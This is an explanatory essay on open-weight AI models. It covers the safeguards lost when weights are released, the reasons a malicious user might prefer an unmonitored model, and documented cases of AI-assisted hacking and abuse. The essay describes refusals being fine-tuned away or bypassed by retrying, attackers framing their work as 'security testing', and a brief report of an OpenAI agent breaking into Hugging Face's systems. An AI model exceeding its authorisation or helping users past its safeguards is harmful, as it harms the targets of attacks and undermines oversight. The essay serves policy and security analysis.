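# Open-Weight Models and the Spread of GPT-4-Level Capability

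## What is an open-weight model, and what does its release change?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A recent and very large one is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI put on the download site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a service such as a chatbot or a programming interface. Closed models have mostly held the frontier, meaning the best performance of any publicly available model at a given date, and open-weight models have followed some months behind. This lag matters for policy because AI that helps programmers and biologists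 can also help criminals, and a developer has far less power over what people do with a model once they have their own copy.

### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a big file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. Nobody writes the weights by hand; they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can reuse and change the model, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats weights as the component that matters most for governance.

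To run a model, a program converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, without changing the weights, until the answer is complete.

A model's weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model further on a much smaller body of material, chosen to change the model's behaviour. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it on human feedback (OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

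Training and running a model both take compute, or computing work, which researchers count in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training takes far more of it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The trained model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB, small enough to load onto one 80 GB chip. It uses only 5.1 billion of those weights for any one token, so each token takes roughly ten billion operations, which such a chip completes in a tiny fraction of a second. Someone who downloads the file gets the result of the training and pays only to store and run the model.

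Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that fine-tuning needs little data and compute compared with the original training. Some techniques need even less because they adjust only a small set of added numbers. Developers also build on finished models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training its July model, Kimi K3.

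OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning it on human feedback, and the two versions did equally well on average. So the model's knowledge seems to come mostly from pre-training, and its behavior, including refusing harmful requests, mostly from later training. If that holds generally, someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals should expect it to keep most of its ability.

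### What a developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer has several chances to stop or detect misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these safeguards when a model's weights are released, and the table follows its account.

| Safeguard | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
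|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests, and the developer can retrain it when people find a way round | Refusals come with the download, but users can fine-tune them away |
| Filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | The developer can publish filters too; users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse across many requests | Ends for every privately run copy |
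| Identity checks and bans | The developer can ask who a customer is and close the account | Ends: a downloaded copy needs no account |
| Repair | One fix reaches every user | The developer can issue a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Ends: existing copies go on working |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard here that is part of the model file, and they can be easy to overcome. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, described one case in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but it complied after testers asked again a few times, without any fine-tuning.

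A developer can withdraw a closed model after finding a problem with it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count was getting over 3 million downloads a month. Download sites can still remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Motivated misusers can find a copy that somebody else saved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. One of the two organisations behind the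 framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself, which gives the framework some extra weight.

Closed models are not safe either. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* these attacks still succeed at a high rate. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, which would remove the developer's control as surely as a release would, though there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But while the weights stay private, the developer can detect a jailbreak, patch it and ban the people who used it.

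### Open-weight, open-source and actually runnable

Most open-weight models are not open-source, though news stories often call them that. Open-source software comes with everything anyone needs to rebuild it, under a licence that allows almost any use. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't reproduce it. Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. Some developers offer only an app, while others let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers.

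Licences also vary. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Meta's restrictions on Llama include a ban on military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users ignored it. The risk of misuse therefore depends much less on the licence than on whether the weights can be downloaded.

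Even so, a legal right to run a model is of little use to someone without the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's release from access to it. They estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before adding servers. K3.1 Pro is far larger. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, on the Chinese site IT Home. Just holding the compressed version would take eighteen 80 GB chips. By contrast, the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 GB of memory, so a good home computer can run it, and OpenAI publishes instructions for running it with widely used programs such as Ollama.

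A user can run a large open-weight model without buying a rack of chips, either by renting chips from a cloud company or by paying a hosting company that already runs the model. A host can monitor and filter use just as a closed developer does, which restores some supervision, but the user can leave for a laxer host. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That is probably right on the day of release, but it becomes less reassuring with time. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less, a result listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

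### The benefits of openness

The case for publishing weights is strong, and most people who worry about misuse accept much of it. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. The price can also be very low. At advertised rates, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 on the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, which some safety research requires, and check a developer's statements about it. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can fine-tune a model to serve them, and security teams can adapt one for defence. Small firms can build products without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which weakens the hold of a few rich companies. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), cited wider access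 for small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals as a reason to support open weights. A business can also keep running and fine-tuning a model it has downloaded, whatever the developer later decides. By contrast, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5, sixteen months after its release, and says that in January 2027 customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite that judgement without the condition, and much of the disagreement over openness is about which models meet that condition.

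### GPT-4 as a yardstick

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a closed model that took in text and images and produced text. It performed much better than earlier models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4%, against 70.0% for its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer under comparable conditions. GPT-4 also solved 67% of a set of short programming problems, up from 48% for GPT-3.5. In a widely reported result, OpenAI placed GPT-4 in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in about the bottom 10%.

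The bar exam ranking was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez that used more representative groups of test-takers and put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam and the 45th among qualified attorneys. GPT-4 was also poor at hard programming, with a rating in the bottom 5% on the competition site Codeforces. It still did much better than earlier models on most tests, and that improvement doesn't depend on how lawyers score.

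GPT-4 was a convenient reference point for judging when strong AI would become freely available. It had a release date and published scores on tests that other developers could run, it was well ahead of other models, and outsiders could not download it. OpenAI also withheld its size and the compute used to train it, so developers trying to match it had to work these out for themselves. "GPT-4-level" here means at least as capable as the original March 2023 version; later models under the GPT-4 name were stronger. This is a low bar by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI shut the original down on March 26, 2026, so it is no longer generally available, but any open-weight model that matches it will stay available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

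### The argument in three steps

Put together, these facts suggest an argument about policy:

1. Some malicious users prefer a weaker model that they can run freely to a stronger one behind a monitored service.
2. Each level of capability reaches freely runnable models after a delay.
3. Policy must therefore plan for the best freely runnable model as well as for the best model.

The table of lost safeguards shows why malicious users might choose open-weight models, but it doesn't establish the claim that they do. A closed model is easier to use and needs no hardware. If a jailbreak or a stolen account were enough for nearly all abusers, open-weight models would add little to the harm.

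The claim about delay describes diffusion, the spread of a level of capability from its first developer to more and more people. Estimates from Epoch AI and AISI in 2026 mostly put the lag for open-weight models between four and seven months. This pattern lasts only while somebody is willing to train expensive models and release their weights. The lag in a particular dangerous skill could also be much longer than the average over many tests, especially if developers learn to leave that skill out.

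The best closed model is still worth watching, partly because it gives early notice of what people will later be able to download. In the interval, which AISI calls preparation time, defenders know about a capability and can use it themselves before it is available without the same safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and so calls for resilience to their risks. Others would rather try to slow the spread. A person can accept all three steps of the argument and take either side, since planning for a freely available model might mean strengthening defences before it arrives or trying to stop its release.

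## Why would a malicious user choose a weaker model that runs freely?

Lawful users sometimes make this choice too. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's closed model Opus to help investigate. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A malicious user has more reason to make the same choice, since developers design these safeguards with such people in mind.

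### The two sides of the choice

Closed models are usually more capable and more convenient, but a malicious user has to weigh those advantages against refusals, records, bans, the risk of being identified, a price for each use and the chance that the developer changes the model.

A hosted model's logs may deter malicious users more than its refusals do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points out that even if hackers keep their accounts and get the model to help them, they leave a log of their methods, goals and targets, which defenders can read if they later discover the abuse. Saxe thinks this deterred many attackers from using AI agents until Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the frontier. This is an experienced person's judgement and isn't based on a count of attackers who held back.

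Either a local model or a paid service can be cheaper, depending on the user. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest paid service. Another estimated that it would take six years to recover the cost of an Apple computer. So local use is cheap for people who already own the machine and use it heavily.

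Members of the forum also complained that unannounced updates to closed models had broken their work, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They still found closed models more capable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that safety updates make a model less useful to malicious users, which gives them an extra incentive to keep the old version.

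### Early statements of the preference

The worry predates ChatGPT. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discussed offering AI only through a central service, and asked whether people shut out of the service could simply develop the technology themselves. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), McGuffie and Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute tested how extremists might use GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. They judged OpenAI's preventative measures strong and saw the danger in "unregulated copycat technology". This seems to be the earliest clear statement that abusers would do better with a copy nobody supervises. But McGuffie and Newhouse had in mind a copy about as good as GPT-3, so the abuser would not have to accept a weaker model.

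*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that unless enough developers restrict access, propagandists "can simply gravitate toward models with less severe restrictions", provided that public models are good enough for the purpose. A few months later, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) noted that openness lets malicious users work more covertly. That August, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) considered weaker models specifically, calculating how much worse an open model could be before a propagandist would prefer a monitored one.

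### A worked example

Suppose someone plans 1,000 attempts at a harmful task. Then:

expected successes = attempts × chance the model complies × chance it succeeds if it complies

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance it complies | 20% | 100% |
| Chance it succeeds if it complies | 50% | 8% |
| Expected successes | 100 | 80 |

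The open-weight model is less than a sixth as good at the task as the closed model, but it produces four-fifths as many successes because it never refuses. A user who cared only about results would still pick the closed model.

Now add a 10% chance, over the whole campaign, that the service identifies the user. Let L be the number of successes that the user would give up to avoid this. The closed model is then worth 100 − 0.1L, against 80 for the open-weight model, and the two break even at L = 200. Someone who would lose only an account and an afternoon might set L at 5, which leaves the closed model clearly better at 99.5. Someone who would go to prison might set L at 900, which leaves it worth only 10. (This counts only the risk that the service adds. Banks, victims and police can trace a crime in other ways, and running a model privately does nothing about those.)

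Ability also has a break-even point. If L is 500, the closed model is worth 50, and the open-weight model matches it with a success rate of 5%. Below 5%, the closed model is the better choice despite its risk. If the open-weight model can't do the task at all, it produces no successes however freely it runs, so the user does better with the closed model when L is below 1,000 and without AI when L is above 1,000.

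Serious attackers seem to have been in that last position in 2020, though more because the models were too weak than because of fear. Threat analysts consulted for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had seen no convincing demonstration that language models generated text significantly better than existing methods, and concluded that the models might not be worth much investment.

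On long tasks, a weaker model is more likely to fail completely than a small gap in general ability would suggest. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 67% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, and at 70% less than once in a thousand tries. Retrying helps when a failed attempt does the user little harm. A scammer loses little when a message fails, and in the example could match the closed model's 100 successes by making 250 more attempts with the open-weight one, but a failed break-in may alert the target.

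Controls on the best closed models therefore still deny abusers some capability as long as open models lag behind. Both early 2023 papers made this point, even as they warned about open models.

### Musser's propagandist

Musser's model is more detailed, and it uses real wages. A propagandist wants a large number of social media posts. A language model drafts them, and a worker checks each draft and throws out the bad ones. If the closed model's developer detects the abuse and bans the account, the worker loses between half an hour and two hours before production resumes. Considering running costs only, the propagandist prefers the closed model as long as

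penalty per detection × chance of detection per draft < cost of drafting and checking × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

where p₁ is the share of the closed model's drafts that are usable and p₂ is the open model's share. The left side is what monitoring costs the propagandist per draft. The right side is what a worse model costs in extra checking. If the models are equally good, the right side is zero and any monitoring at all tips the choice.

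Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from reports on Russian operations. If a monitored model and an open one both give usable drafts more than half the time, and the open one is 90% as good, then detecting about one draft in 500 is enough to make the propagandist switch to the open model. The propagandist loses little by switching, since monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. Without an open model, monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million by driving the operation back to human writers. These dollar figures are rough, and for a similar pair of models Musser's sensitivity analysis puts the added cost at $740,000, with a 95% interval from $44,000 to $3 million.

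Small campaigns have less reason to choose an open model because it takes money to set up. Suppose $600 of fine-tuning makes an open model as good as a closed one whose developer detects one draft in 1,000. Musser estimates that the open model then pays off only beyond roughly 130,000 posts. Musser also doubts that propagandists weigh costs this carefully. They were slow to adopt faked video after it became possible, and ease of use may matter more to them than cost.

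This model leaves out the fear of punishment. In it, being detected wastes only a little of a worker's time, which is plausible for a propagandist employed by their own government. Anyone who could be arrested should switch to an open-weight model sooner.

### Which malicious users should prefer open models?

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, sorted malicious users by skill and resources: curious or ideological amateurs, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups with long-term plans, such as state-backed ones. The worked example suggests that it also matters how obviously harmful their requests are and what they stand to lose.

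**Fraudsters** have fairly weak reasons to leave closed models. Much of what they need looks like ordinary business writing, and losing an account does them little harm. They have more reason to use an open model when the fraud is a long conversation, such as a fake romance, because the provider's log would then contain the whole scheme. Saxe expects fine-tuned open models to run such conversations with very little human supervision.

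**Makers of illegal images** have the clearest reason to prefer open models. Seger and colleagues list child sexual abuse material among the misuses of AI models. The request itself makes the crime obvious, so a well-run service should refuse nearly every time, and a user who is identified can go to prison. The task also doesn't require long plans or expert reasoning, so it matters little if the model is much weaker than the best ones.

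Skilled criminals can make up for some of a model's weakness. Lawfare reports that open-weight models already help experts find software vulnerabilities faster, though they can't run a whole campaign on request. But the same article mentions a lone hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, against at least 14 companies. Transmit Security, a company that reviewed Google's and OpenAI's threat reports, expects criminals to use different models for different parts of an operation.

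**Terrorists** have a lot to lose from discovery and may need only one success. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, calls an open-weight model without safeguards close to an ideal terrorist technology, because there is no account, no logging and no provider who can withdraw access. It takes its criteria for such a technology from a sceptical article in the same publication, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, which argues that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but that there is limited evidence so far that it makes terrorists much more capable.

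Broekaret and Clarke summarise Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to conceal, simple to use and available off the shelf. These criteria could favour either a private model or a chatbot, because a private model is easier to conceal than a chatbot account, but the chatbot is simpler for most people to use. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes terrorists' adoption of generative AI as relatively slow. If a terrorist needs help with something really difficult, a weak model is also likely to get it wrong.

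**States** can pay for almost any option, but using a foreign company's service puts their secrecy at risk. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the groups had been running the weights on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed access, but the reasoning is sound. The case is also some evidence against a preference for open models, since these groups used the monitored service even though they had secrets to protect. States could train their own models instead, but Musser finds this a poor investment, at least for propaganda, because it costs less than fine-tuning a free model only beyond about 410 million posts.

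A user's preference for an open model doesn't settle how much harm its release adds. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the time until a group finds an adequate substitute as random, with a rate of λ per year. If a model has usefulness q, releasing it raises the group's expected capability after t years by

q × e^(−λt)

Commey assumes λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of just over a year for a substitute. After one year, about 61% would have a substitute even without the release, so the release adds only about 39% of q. Opportunistic attackers mostly have no other route, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly all of q. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but their ordering is believable. States may well like open models but gain little from any particular release, while petty criminals and lone extremists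 gain a lot if they can get the model to work.

### Objections to the preference

Many harmful requests look innocent, so closed models fulfil them too. In a discussion on the blog AI Snake Oil, one of its writers argued that no developer can stop a model from writing phishing emails. The malicious part is the link or attachment, which the model never sees, and a developer that blocked persuasive personal emails would block marketers as well. One reader replied that a service can look beyond a single email to the account, all of that user's requests and how they compare with everyone else's.

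The reply works for someone who sends thousands of similar emails, but not for someone who needs a single good one. If the closed model in the worked example complied every time, it would produce 500 successes against 80, and L would have to exceed 4,200 before the open model came out ahead. A lot of everyday abuse is probably like this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* argues that students who cheat and websites that churn out spam don't need open models, because no developer can reliably tell their requests from legitimate ones. It also questions whether the cost of writing lies is what limits influence operations. If it isn't, cheaper text of any kind changes less than Musser's savings suggest.

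*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) faults a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues for not showing that open models had contributed to any cybersecurity incident by helping to create malware. That criticism was fair, but it concerns how much harm had occurred, and a malicious user's reasons for preferring an open model don't depend on that.

Stolen and resold access is a bigger problem for the argument. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes brokers who offer accounts and credentials for closed models, including tiers that AI companies reserve for vetted security teams. Another security company, ThreatDown, traced some of the most active criminal AI tools to mainstream providers' models. In the worked example, resale can reverse the choice even for a user with a lot to lose. If buying through a broker cuts the chance of identification from 10% to 1%, a user with L at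 900 values the closed model at 91 before the broker's fee, and the open one still at 80.

The broker can't free buyers from the developer, who can still see every request, and buyers now have to trust a criminal as well. ReliaQuest reports that buyers want fewer guardrails, a lower risk of bans and more reliable behaviour. People pay for these things on a closed model, which suggests that they value freedom but that many aren't yet willing to give up capability to get it.

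Running a large model also takes money and skill. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says that users of open weights avoid service fees but must pay for computing, engineering and checking, and that a cheap model that reports many false vulnerabilities can cost more in checking than it saves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and is mainly concerned with highly motivated users.

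But only one person needs the skill to alter a model, because others can download the result. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders had labelled as free of guardrails. *Guardrails Under Test* calls the size of the largest models a logistics barrier, which falls as soon as someone with enough computers offers an altered model as a service. Saxe expects a black market in such services. Some criminals may not even have to pay for computers, since Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that hackers can easily take over other people's machines that are already running open models.

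A black-market service, like any host, brings back some supervision. Its operator can also raise the price or disappear, and police who seize the servers may find every customer's requests on them. Only people who run the model on their own hardware avoid supervision entirely, and for now that usually means using a smaller model or spending a lot of money.

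## What do attackers and abusers use in practice?

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It said attackers were pairing automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Such resellers sell access to paid AI services without permission, so some attackers are using hosted models rather than open-weight ones.

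The hacking software is a separate program that prompts a language model for each step of an attack and then carries out the answer. Security teams use such programs to test their own defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC named Artex as the predominant one. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on October 8, after attackers had started using it, but other people already had copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, most of which first appeared after the withdrawal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that not all of them belong to attackers, since researchers and legitimate testers also use Artex.

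Artex works with both open and closed models, so its use in an attack doesn't show which kind the attacker used. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report of break-ins at the two agencies, and Martin mentions Artex's reported role in a breach of the European Commission. These incidents are relevant to open-weight models only if the hackers used one with Artex.

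### What the Artex attackers chose

Where investigators have identified the model, it has usually been Chinese. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on attacker-controlled Artex installations. Artex also accepts Claude and GPT, so attackers chose these models when they could have connected a stronger one. The FBI attributes the choice to a good balance of ability, a fairly low price, and no visible guardrails when the user presents the work as security testing.

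That supports part of the claim that some malicious users prefer a weaker model they can use freely. But price might explain much of that preference. DeepSeek was much cheaper than Claude in AISI's hacking test, so a law-abiding tester on a small budget might well choose it too. The FBI's reasons don't include privacy.

The best-documented case is a series of attacks on South Korean banks. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that seven financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October 2026. The FBI says the attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike found infrastructure connected to the campaign, where the attacker had left working files in folders that anyone could open (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The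 files showed that the attacker's AI-driven tool, Artex, mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and that the attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

Vehent, a security engineer, is generally right to conclude that closing accounts no longer works against attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, but this attacker probably wasn't doing so. CrowdStrike thought it likely that the attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). If the reseller was running its own copy of the model, the release of the weights made the attacker's access possible. But if it was passing requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could in principle have seen them, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have worked just as well for the attacker.

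News coverage of the case could also mislead readers about which model the attacker used. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) says that the suspect used Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code is a program for working with an AI agent, and users can connect it to other companies' models. At least some of the attacker's sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, though Claude may have powered others.

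A second campaign involved a group with far more to hide. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a hacking group linked to China that used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), deeply compromised the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike is the only source for these findings. Such a group may worry less about a Chinese company seeing its requests than about an American company seeing them. If so, the provider's nationality matters as well as the model's openness.

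Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said the DeepSeek models were older and had safeguards that were easy to overcome. If a model refused, attackers could start a new session and try again, which "worked well enough" for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes of receiving very basic instructions.

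The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their activity was noisy enough to detect easily, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware queries a language model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun using such programs in active operations. The best-known is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine. Google identified it in June 2025, and Vehent calls it the first malware observed querying a language model in a real attack.

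APT28's program PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. APT28 could choose its model freely, but it gave up the privacy of running the model itself because PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests through Hugging Face's online service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's closed model Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour, and that many of these programs are still experimental.

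PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware prototype by researchers at New York University, used a model on the local machine, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, and its academic origin emerged later. The prototype shows that the method can work, but not how often criminals use it.

There is one reported case of attackers running open-weight models themselves. Vehent cites a September 2026 report in which Google's analysts describe a hacking group linked to China installing such models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. Using the victim's computers spares the group the hardware cost that normally makes a large model hard to run privately.

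### Attacks through closed models

The most prominent counterexample to the preference for open-weight models is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Adamski, Joyce and Ames (2025), in *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, identify the attackers as GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and say that AI worked autonomously across nearly all stages of the operation. Vehent puts the autonomous share at roughly 80 to 90 percent. The group had good reason to keep its activity out of an American company's logs, and with state backing it could presumably have afforded to run a model privately. It still used Claude, until Anthropic detected the campaign and shut it down.

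Many less important attackers also used closed models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used Claude for offensive tooling such as malware, based on the percentage in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Vehent notes that OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025. The lone hacker in Lawfare's article relied on two closed models.

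The prominent agent attacks of 2025 ran on closed models, while many of those in autumn 2026 ran on DeepSeek. One explanation is that open-weight models had become good enough. Even a modest improvement could have taken them past the break-even point in the worked example.

Better hacking software probably matters too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as late as September 22, 2026, observers had not seen attacks rise to match the record number of software patches. The rise that the NCSC later described came within months of Artex's release, and by Loui's account older models already worked well enough for many attackers. Anthropic likewise expects that the software around a model will come to distinguish the most dangerous users. If so, an open-weight model can become more dangerous well after its release, with no change to its weights,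 when somebody writes a better program to drive it.

### Criminal chatbots

Criminals also sell chatbots that they advertise as free of restrictions. Some of these run on private, altered copies of open-weight models. The first WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021.

Others are ordinary commercial models under a different name. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that one newer chatbot called WormGPT used Grok and another used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) found that Xanthorox, which its seller presented as a custom, private AI, used commercial products, including Gemini. ThreatDown also traced some of the most active criminal tools to mainstream providers.

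A criminal chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its users depend on open weights, though it does show demand for models that don't refuse. Buyers who believe nobody is watching may also be wrong, since the company that runs the underlying model can still see what they ask.

### Sexual images of children

The strongest evidence that abusers use open models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images, studied one dark-web forum for its 2023 report *How AI Is Being Used to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images there in a month. IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law. The users relied on openly released image generators, chiefly Stable Diffusion, that could run on a good home computer. The report found that offenders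 could download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, where no one could detect it.

This fits the earlier reasoning about who would prefer open models, but offenders will also use a hosted service if its safeguards are weak enough. In January 2026 the IWF said it had found criminal images of girls that appeared to have been made with Grok. The images were on a forum whose users said they had used Grok to make them.

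### What investigators can and can't see

Almost everything known about these cases depends on somebody having been in a position to look.

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, 2026 | DeepSeek, GLM, Grok | CrowdStrike found the attacker's files open to the internet |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | The group's own server exposed its records from time to time |
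| APT28's malware, 2025 | Qwen | Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the program |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic detected the abuse on its own service |
| 832 banned accounts, 2025–26 | Claude | Anthropic reviewed its own records |
| Dark-web forum, 2023 | Open image models | IWF analysts examined what offenders had posted |

A company that hosts a closed model has records of every request, staff who look for abuse, and some reason to publish what they find. Nobody has such records for a model on a private machine. Investigators learn about misuse there only if the user makes a mistake, leaves the model on a victim's system, talks about it or gets arrested. The two big DeepSeek cases were discovered because the attackers were careless, and more careful attackers may be doing the same things undetected.

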